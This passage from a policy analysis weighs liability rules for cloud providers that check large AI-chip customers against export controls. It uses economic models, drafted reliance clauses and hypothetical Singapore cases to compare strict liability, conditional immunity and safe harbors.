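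Economic theory offers some support for strict liability. Shavell uses the example of taxis that sometimes hit pedestrians. Let *x* be how carefully the driver drives, *c(x)* the cost of providing a ride, and *l(x)* the average accident loss per ride. The best level of care minimizes *c(x)* + *l(x)*. Under strict liability, the driver pays both, so he chooses that level, and competition sets the fare at *c(x)* + *l(x)*. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver pays for no accidents, so the fare is only *c(x)*. Rides are then too cheap, people take too many of them, and more pedestrians get hurt. Having no liability is worse still, because drivers also don't take care.

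For cloud computing, this means the price of renting chips should include the harm that disguised customers do even when everyone has been careful. But Shavell's proof assumes that injurers pay for all the harm they cause and that running the legal system costs nothing. A provider that breaks export rules often won't be caught. Any fine it does pay goes to the treasury, so compensating victims is not a reason to impose one.

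Another risk is that gatekeepers who raise prices to cover their liability will lose only law-abiding clients, as Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability*. A university laboratory might no longer be able to afford the chips, while a company with no legal way to get them will pay the extra. But Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely, so whether strict liability is worth having depends largely on how much extra checking it produces.

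### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show how the rules affect that decision. All the numbers are invented, and the amount of harm in particular is a guess.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom are hiding a parent company that makes the rental illegal. The provider's verifier catches 18 and misses 2. Each miss does $50 million of harm to outsiders. The government discovers 30 percent of misses and can impose a penalty equal to the harm, so a miss costs a strictly liable provider $15 million on average.

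The provider can buy a second check that costs $2,000 per customer and catches half of the disguised customers it covers. Checking everyone costs $20 million and catches, on average, 1 of the 2 disguised customers. Checking only the 500 customers with red flags costs $1 million. On average, those 500 include 1.6 of the 2 disguised customers, so the check catches 0.8.

Under full immunity, the provider never pays a penalty. Under strict liability, it pays for every miss that the government discovers. Under conditional immunity, it pays only if the customer had red flags and the provider skipped the second check. The cost to society is the cost of the second checks plus the harm. It excludes penalties, which only move money from the provider to the treasury.

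| Second check (costs in $ million) | Misses left | Cost to society | Provider's cost: full immunity | Provider's cost: strict liability | Provider's cost: conditional immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| The 500 with red flags | 1.2 | 61 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1 | 70 | 20 | 35 | 20 |

A provider with full immunity checks nobody, which is the worst result for society. Strict liability and conditional immunity both lead it to check the 500, which is the best result.

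The provider never checks every customer, because even under strict liability the full check would cost it $20 million and save it only $15 million in expected penalties. Society would be $30 million better off with the full check than with no second check, but in this example the provider's choice does no damage because the targeted check is better still. A check on a customer with red flags prevents $80,000 of harm on average, while a check on any other customer prevents about $1,050 and costs $2,000.

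The two successful rules affect prices very differently. Strict liability adds $19 million to the provider's costs, or $1,900 per customer, while conditional immunity adds only $100 per customer. The remaining harm is $6,000 per customer, so by Shavell's reasoning, chips are too cheap under both rules, but much more so under conditional immunity. Anyone who shares Hamdani's worry about driving away honest customers would prefer the smaller increase.

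### When the result changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It excludes full immunity because a fully immune provider never pays for a second check.

| Changed assumption | Best for society | Strict liability | Conditional immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check costs $500 | Check everyone | The 500 | The 500 |
| A check costs $39 | Check everyone | Everyone | The 500 |
| Harm and penalty are $200 million per miss | Check everyone | The 500 | The 500 |
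| Red flags are no better than chance | Check everyone | Nobody | The 500 |
| The penalty is only $3 million | Check the 500 | Nobody | The 500 |
| The penalty is only $377,700 | Check the 500 | Nobody | Nobody |
| A second check raises the chance of a penalty for remaining misses to 50% | Check the 500 | Nobody | The 500 |

The first two rows use the bottom of the banks' range and Commerce's estimate. At $4,500, the top of the banks' range, the original result holds. If checks are cheap or the harm is very large, society would gain from checking everyone, but conditional immunity gives the provider no reason to check more than the 500. A strictly liable provider would check more if each check cost less than about $316. However, a $39 check is unlikely to catch as many disguised customers as a $2,000 one.

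The size of the penalty matters more. At $377,700, the lowest figure in the table and the one from the earlier OFAC example, the provider would not buy a second check under either rule. It would buy one if the penalty were above about $4.2 million under strict liability, or above about $2.1 million under conditional immunity.

Conditional immunity can work with a smaller penalty than strict liability because checking saves the provider more. Under strict liability, the targeted check saves the provider only the penalties for the 0.8 customers it catches. Under conditional immunity, it saves the penalties for all 1.6 disguised customers with red flags, including those it misses. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe the same difference in accident law, where a sanction somewhat smaller than the harm can still produce the right amount of care under a negligence rule but produces too little under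 strict liability.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors in choosing between liability and direct safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and administrative costs. A small provider could not pay $50 million, and in the model 70 percent of misses escape any penalty. Both are reasons for the government to specify some of the checks in advance instead of relying on the threat of a fine.

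The usual remedy for a low chance of detection is a larger penalty. Hamdani gives the standard formula, which divides the harm by the chance of detection. Here the penalty would be $50 million divided by 0.3, or about $167 million per miss. A strictly liable provider's expected costs would then equal society's, so it would choose the best check in every row of the table except the last three. Two of those rows assume a different penalty, which the formula would replace, and the last assumes a different chance of detection, for which the formula would give a different figure.

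But a larger penalty also gives the provider more reason to drop customers. Suppose it earns $20,000 from each of the 500 customers with red flags, and each of them would lose $100,000 without the provider's chips. Dropping all 500 costs the provider $10 million in profit and leaves 0.4 disguised customers, who cost it $6 million in expected penalties. The total is $16 million, which is less than the $19 million it would cost the provider to keep and check the 500. For society, dropping them costs $60 million in losses to the provider and those customers, plus $20 million in harm. That total of $80 million is more than the $61 million cost to society if the provider keeps and checks them.

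With the $167 million penalty, dropping these customers would save the provider $31 million instead of $3 million. Under conditional immunity, the provider would keep them, because checking all 500 costs $1 million and dropping them costs $10 million. If it did drop them and the disguised customers found another provider, society would lose the honest customers' business without preventing the harm.

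Conditional immunity has its own weakness, since someone must decide what counts as a red flag. Suppose officials add so many signs that 5,000 customers match at least one, and checking them all catches 0.9 disguised customers instead of 0.8. The provider would pay $10 million for the checks to keep its immunity, and the cost to society would rise from $61 million to $65 million. A strictly liable provider would keep checking only the original 500 customers, provided it could tell which signs were useless.

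## How a reliance clause for cloud providers would decide hard cases

Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed that cloud providers check who rents large numbers of AI chips. They have written much more about who should do the checking than about who should pay when a check is wrong.

### Proposals that put the duty on the provider

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) called on the US government to ensure that providers run such checks. It gave the government four tasks: set a threshold of computing power that exempts ordinary customers, tell providers what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report, build enough expertise to run and enforce the scheme, and persuade other countries to align with it. None of these tasks deals with a provider that checked honestly but got the wrong answer.

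In 2024 Heim and colleagues developed the idea that cloud providers could act as intermediaries in AI regulation, in a paper called *Governing Through the Cloud*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) borrows that paper's way of measuring what a customer has used, which multiplies four numbers:

computing used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

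Twice a year, providers would send the Bureau of Industry and Security or accredited auditors each customer's total computing use, with supporting billing and usage records. If the customer in the Singapore case ran its thousand H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would perform about 10^24 operations a month. An accurate report would show that the customer was large but would still list it under its Singapore name.

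*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which big providers would have to refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified users and let regulators inspect their records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a refused customer could still split its work among several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would deal with this by having providers share information. But one provider might then accept a customer because another already had, which would make reliance more common and spread any mistake the first provider made.

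These proposals all leave the duty with the provider. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also supported customer identification in their response to the 2024 proposal. They wanted the Bureau to delay its plans for monitoring AI models until allied countries adopted similar rules, because otherwise developers might move to foreign providers.

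### Who wants a safe harbor, and on what terms

Most requests for protection come from industry. In its comments on the 2024 proposal, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for very generous terms. A provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or certified that it was American. The provider could accept a foreign individual's stated identity unless it had specific reasons to believe the identity was false. For a foreign company, the provider would meet its duty to identify the owners by asking in good faith at least twice, during and after sign-up, and then once a year, so a company that never answered could apparently keep its account.

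The coalition would give this protection only to providers whose policies or contracts let them suspend a customer they have reason to suspect of illegal activity. It pointed to a federal rule on television captions, which lets a distributor rely on a program maker's certificate unless the distributor "knows or should have known" that it is false. But a regulator can usually find a program maker, because program makers want viewers to find them, while a company that rents chips through a nominee may disappear as soon as anyone asks questions.

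The US-China Business Council's *Comment on Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) sets out stricter terms. The council, which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, was writing about the Affiliates Rule, now on hold. An exporter would be protected if it obtained extracts from official company registers, bought a report from a reputable ownership-data firm, had the customer swear that listed parties did not own half of it, and found no evidence to the contrary. It could then rely on the result for 365 days unless credible new information suggested ownership had changed.

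The council argues that strict liability suits OFAC better than the Bureau because OFAC has a single list and government intelligence about ownership, while exporters under the Affiliates Rule must work out indirect ownership that is often secret. This makes OFAC's system sound easier than it is, because OFAC's 50 Percent Rule covers unlisted companies too. The council's safe harbor would also apply only to "non-sensitive items", which presumably excludes advanced AI chips.

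BSA (2024), the software industry's trade association, suggested instead that foreign customers who rent very large amounts of computing power should report this to the government themselves, and that providers should only have to check that they had done so. BSA mentioned a threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, the Singapore customer would take about eight years to reach that, so it would not have had to report a typical rental.

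BSA's *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule*, a letter from August 2026, mentions that the association had also asked for safe harbors from that rule. It describes how a company depends on the Bureau to issue guidance, on data firms to identify the affiliates, and on screening vendors to publish the results before the company can test and use them.

In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposed making anti-abuse programs the normal route and customer identification the fallback. It warned that identity checks on foreigners would lead attackers to sign up through American front men and could create "a false sense of security".

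Detailed public arguments against a safe harbor for cloud providers are hard to find. None of Feldgoise and Dohmen's four recommendations concerns a safe harbor. The closest opposing case is from banking, where FinCEN refused a full safe harbor in 2016. Companies may develop the debate when they file comments on the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster has suggested commenting on the rule's chip threshold and on how the Bureau adds up chips at different sites.

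### Three possible clauses

The clauses below are drafts for comparison. Each assumes a rule that requires a provider to find out where a large customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule also forbids the provider, unless it has a license, to supply a "restricted customer", meaning one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The maximum penalty is twice what the customer paid. Unlike 15 CFR 744.24, the rule does not require the government to prove knowledge, so only the clause can protect an honest provider.

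The *permissive clause* resembles the British bank rule:

> A provider may use another person's check of a customer as its own. If that person did not take reasonable care, the provider is liable as if it had been careless itself. If neither was careless, the provider is not liable.

The *protective clause* excuses the provider even when the other person was careless, but has more conditions:

> A provider that supplies a restricted customer by mistake is not liable if it proves that:
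>
> (a) it relied on a source that the Bureau had named for this purpose;
>
> (b) the source had itself verified where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters;
>
> (c) the source had done so within the past 90 days;
>
> (d) the provider had resolved every red flag that it knew of or that its own records showed;
>
> (e) it kept the source's answer and its notes on red flags until five years after the rental ended; and
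>
> (f) it cut off the customer within three days of learning of the error, and told the Bureau within ten.

The *reduced-penalty clause* is a version of sanctions law with the discount written into the rule:

> A provider that supplies a restricted customer is liable even if it was not careless and did not know the customer was restricted. If it made reasonable inquiries of its own and reported the error promptly, the penalty may not exceed 10 percent of what the customer paid.

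If the Singapore customer paid $4 million, the full penalty would be up to $8 million and the reduced one up to $400,000. The gap is deliberately large to give providers a good reason to do second checks. In the earlier numerical model, a flat penalty of $400,000 would be too small to make those checks worthwhile, but here a provider that skips them risks up to $8 million.

### Why the protective clause has these conditions

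The list of named sources means a provider doesn't have to guess whether the government will approve its choice. It also lets the Bureau choose only sources that have their own legal duty and face penalties, as the US bank rule does. The US-China Business Council would accept any "reputable" data firm, so the government and the exporter might argue about what that word means after a breach. If the Bureau removes a verifier from the list, providers should have a short period to replace that verifier's certificates. Otherwise they could suddenly be breaking the law, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned would happen to a provider if the government withdrew approval of its abuse program.

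Condition (b) stops a provider from relying on an accurate answer to a different question, such as who a company's legal shareholder is. The word "itself" excludes a verifier that copied its answer from a register. Verifiers should already have some experience identifying ultimate parents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to send advanced chips to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the recipient is.

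The 90 days in condition (c) run from the date the source examined the evidence, so a provider that downloads an extract today gets no protection if the registry last did so 14 months ago. The council's 365-day limit seems too long for a large rental of AI chips. If the Chinese parent bought the customer six weeks after the check, it could use the chips for another 323 days before the provider had to check again, compared with 48 days under the 90-day limit. The shorter limit would require about four reports a year, which at $3,000 each would cost $12,000, or 0.3 percent of a $4 million rental.

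Condition (d) covers information that the provider can see and the verifier can't. It includes the provider's own records so that a company cannot protect itself by keeping its billing staff and compliance staff apart. The council fears that under the Affiliates Rule even a rumor could force an exporter to stop and investigate. The Bureau could reduce that problem by publishing a short list of the warning signs that count. To resolve a warning sign, a provider would have to ask about it and get an answer that is backed by some evidence and that a reasonable person would believe.

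A provider has to prove that it met the conditions, so it needs records. BSA wanted to limit retention of customer records to 90 days, instead of the two years in the 2024 proposal, because stored personal information attracts thieves. This is a good reason not to keep copies of customers' passports, but condition (e) requires the provider to keep only the source's answer and its own notes. A provider worried about sanctions would keep these records longer than the clause requires, because since 2024 the government has had ten years to bring sanctions cases.

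Condition (f) protects a provider only while it is honestly mistaken. Providers should be able to cut off the customer, since even the Internet Infrastructure Coalition would protect only those that have reserved the right to suspend service. Telling the Bureau is harder. BSA argued that the Stored Communications Act bars cloud providers from giving the government a customer's name, address or payment details without a subpoena or other legal process. The act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so providers could require that consent in their contracts. It would be safer for Congress to write an exception into the law.

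### Six versions of the Singapore case

The table shows who would pay a penalty in each version if the customer has paid $4 million. The customer would also owe a penalty if it lied, but the table assumes that the government cannot collect it.

| What went wrong | Permissive clause | Protective clause | Reduced-penalty clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forger deceived the registry | Nobody | Nobody, if the registry was a named source that had verified the parent; otherwise the provider, up to $8 million | Provider, up to $400,000 |
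| The entry went stale when the company was sold | Nobody, unless the provider should have noticed | Nobody until the 90 days end; then the provider, if it did not renew the check | Provider, up to 10 percent of payments since the sale |
| The verifier was careless | Provider, up to $8 million, with a claim against the verifier | Verifier, if its supervisor penalizes it | Provider, up to $400,000, with a claim against the verifier |
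| The provider's own data pointed to China | Provider, up to $8 million | Provider, up to $8 million | Provider, up to $8 million |
| A reseller served the final customer | Provider, up to $8 million, if the reseller was careless | Provider, up to $8 million, unless a named source had verified the final customer | Provider, up to $400,000 if it had made reasonable inquiries; otherwise up to $8 million |
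| A sanctioned person also owned the customer, and hid it from everyone | Provider, to OFAC only | Provider, to OFAC only | Provider, up to $400,000, and also to OFAC |

A provider that escaped a penalty could still face other consequences. Under the November 2026 rule, companies headquartered in the United States can receive advanced chips in Malaysia without the license that other buyers there need, if the exporter files certain reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security could narrow that exemption for everyone if it decided that American-owned data centers were serving too many disguised customers.

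### When the registry was deceived or out of date

Suppose Singapore had a register that examined evidence about ultimate parents, and a forged share agreement hid a customer's Chinese parent from its examiners. The permissive and protective clauses would both excuse the provider. The parent would have had months of computing power, and nobody would be penalized for it. Defenders of the two clauses would answer that a fine on the provider could not have exposed the forgery, and that the provider must stop serving the customer once it learns the truth.

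The reduced-penalty clause would charge the provider up to $400,000 for a mistake it could not have prevented. Supporters of the clause could reply that the provider still keeps at least 90 percent of what it earned from a rental that should never have happened, and that a predictable charge encourages providers to include the risk in their prices. The provider could fairly object that it must also cover its costs from that money, so if its profit margin were below 10 percent, the penalty would turn an honest rental into a loss.

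A provider that relied on an ordinary company register, which records legal shareholders, would fare worse under the protective clause. It would owe up to $8 million despite having consulted an official source, because the register had not verified the parent. The clause's defenders would say that the provider could have known this in advance from the published list. That defence is fair only if at least one source on the list is available in the customer's country. If the Bureau named none in Singapore, providers would in effect have to refuse large customers from there or accept the risk.

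If the registry was right on the day of the check and the customer was sold six weeks later, the permissive clause would leave the parties arguing about how soon a reasonable provider would have checked again. The protective clause sets a date for the next check. A provider that renewed the check on time and then cut off the customer would owe nothing for the 48 days of service after the sale, but one that let the check lapse would owe a penalty for what it supplied after the lapse.

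A buyer who knew the rule could complete the purchase the day after the provider's check and use the chips for almost 90 days. A shorter limit would reduce that period, but more frequent checks would help only if the sale left a trace that the source could find. Requiring named sources to alert providers when they learn of a change would probably be better than requiring a new report every week.

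### When the verifier was careless

In this version, the nominee agreement was in the verifier's file and nobody read it. The permissive clause makes the provider liable for up to $8 million, even though it never had the agreement. If the verifier's contract caps its liability at $30,000, as in the earlier example, the provider could recover less than 1 percent of that maximum from the verifier. Supporters of the clause would argue that the provider chose the verifier and can insist on better terms next time. This argument is more convincing for a large provider that buys thousands of reports than for a small one that buys ten.

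Under the protective clause, the provider keeps the $4 million, while the verifier, which charged $3,000, faces whatever penalty its supervisor can impose. This puts the penalty on the firm that could most easily have prevented the error, though it looks wrong if one compares what the two firms earned. The clause is also more generous to the provider than the British right-to-work scheme is to an employer, which loses its excuse if the verifier fails.

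The result is hard to defend if the verifier risks only a warning, because then neither firm has much reason to improve. A lawmaker uneasy about this could keep the provider's immunity from penalties but require it to give up its profit on the rental, so that it loses nothing by being honest but doesn't gain from the mistake.

### When the provider's own records pointed to China

Suppose a company in Shenzhen paid the invoices and most of the users signed in from there. The billing department saw the payments, but nobody compared them with the verifier's certificate. The provider would face the full penalty under all three clauses, because a good certificate doesn't excuse it for ignoring its own records.

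But honest customers can leave similar traces. BSA pointed out that one cloud customer may connect from dozens of places at once. A Singapore company may have engineers who travel, or a Chinese client that pays some of the company's suppliers directly. If every connection from China counted as a red flag, providers would either ask thousands of pointless questions or drop customers who do business there.

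Even if the customer says that the Shenzhen company is only a client, the provider must still ask what the client receives, which is the most important question. The client may be buying a finished product, such as a film with computer-generated effects, or it may be using the chips through the customer, which the November 2026 rule treats as indirect access.

If providers had to report each customer's usage to the government, a provider might argue that the Bureau had seen the same warning signs and done nothing. This would be a weak defense if the reports mainly showed how much computing each customer used, because that reveals much less about a customer's parent than a payment from Shenzhen does. A Chinese parent training an ordinary language model may use chips much as any other AI company does. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that even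 heavy use of AI to find security flaws in software would always be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice.

### When a reseller stood in between

The provider may have rented the thousand chips to a genuine Singapore reseller with Singapore owners, and the reseller may then have rented them to a company with a Chinese parent. The verifier's certificate for the reseller would be accurate, but it would not cover the company using the chips.

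Under the permissive clause, the provider could rely on the reseller's check of the final customer, but would be liable if the reseller had been careless. The protective clause would normally not protect the provider, because the reseller has an interest in the sale and is not a named source. The provider could gain protection by requiring the reseller to obtain a certificate from a named source for every large final customer and pass it on.

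BSA objected to the 2024 proposal's duties concerning foreign resellers. It argued that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted any government exemption from identification requirements for a provider to cover all its resellers too.

BSA's argument is strong for a reseller with 5,000 small customers. It is weaker when somebody requests a thousand chips at once, because the provider can require a certificate before it allocates them, even if it never sees what runs on them. Some resellers will refuse to name their customers for fear that the provider will poach them. The named source could solve this by certifying that the final customer's parent is not in a restricted country, without naming the customer. But the provider would still need the name to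 screen against sanctions lists, unless another firm did the screening and the provider accepted the risk of errors.

A reseller could also divide a large order among customers that look small but have the same parent. The protective clause should require the certificate to cover customers with the same parent as a single customer. Otherwise, a company that wanted 1,000 chips could set up ten subsidiaries that rented 100 each, and no one would have to ask about any of them.

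### When the customer also had a sanctioned owner

Suppose a person on the SDN List owned 60 percent of the Chinese parent, which owned all of the customer. The verifier took reasonable care, but the owners hid the whole arrangement. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule would block the customer too. The permissive and protective clauses would excuse the provider from the Bureau's penalty, but OFAC could still penalize the provider.

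As under the bank rules, a provider excused under the checking rule is still bound by the separate sanctions ban. The Bureau can waive only its own penalties, not the Treasury's. A certificate that a customer's parent is in Singapore does not permit the provider to deal with a sanctioned person.

IEEPA itself protects people who rely in good faith on a regulation issued under it. A provider might claim that protection if the final version of the 2024 identification rule, which Commerce proposed under IEEPA, included a reliance clause. But a rule about how to check customers does not authorize a provider to serve everyone who passes the check, so OFAC would have a good argument against the claim. The November 2026 rule would help the provider even less, because it is part of the export regulations, which rest mainly on a different act.

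Condition (f) also puts a provider in this position at risk of losing OFAC's penalty discount for voluntary reports if it tells only the Bureau, because OFAC decides case by case whether a report to another agency counts. The provider should therefore report to both agencies on the same day, and a well-drafted clause would make one report count for both.

Two parts of the same government could reach opposite results on the same certificate and the same honest mistake, which is uncomfortable. Supporters of OFAC's discretion would answer that sanctions are meant to cut a person off completely, and that a sanctioned owner who deceived one verifier should not get a period of protected service. But the provider would again depend on that discretion, and a reliance clause is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

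OFAC could remove that uncertainty by issuing a general license, a standing permission for anyone who meets its terms. The license could cover computing services to a customer with a valid certificate until the provider learned of the sanctioned owner. Congress could also write the protection into law, as it did for employers who rely on E-Verify. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would expand the Bureau's powers, so Congress would have to add a clause expressly covering the Treasury's sanctions.
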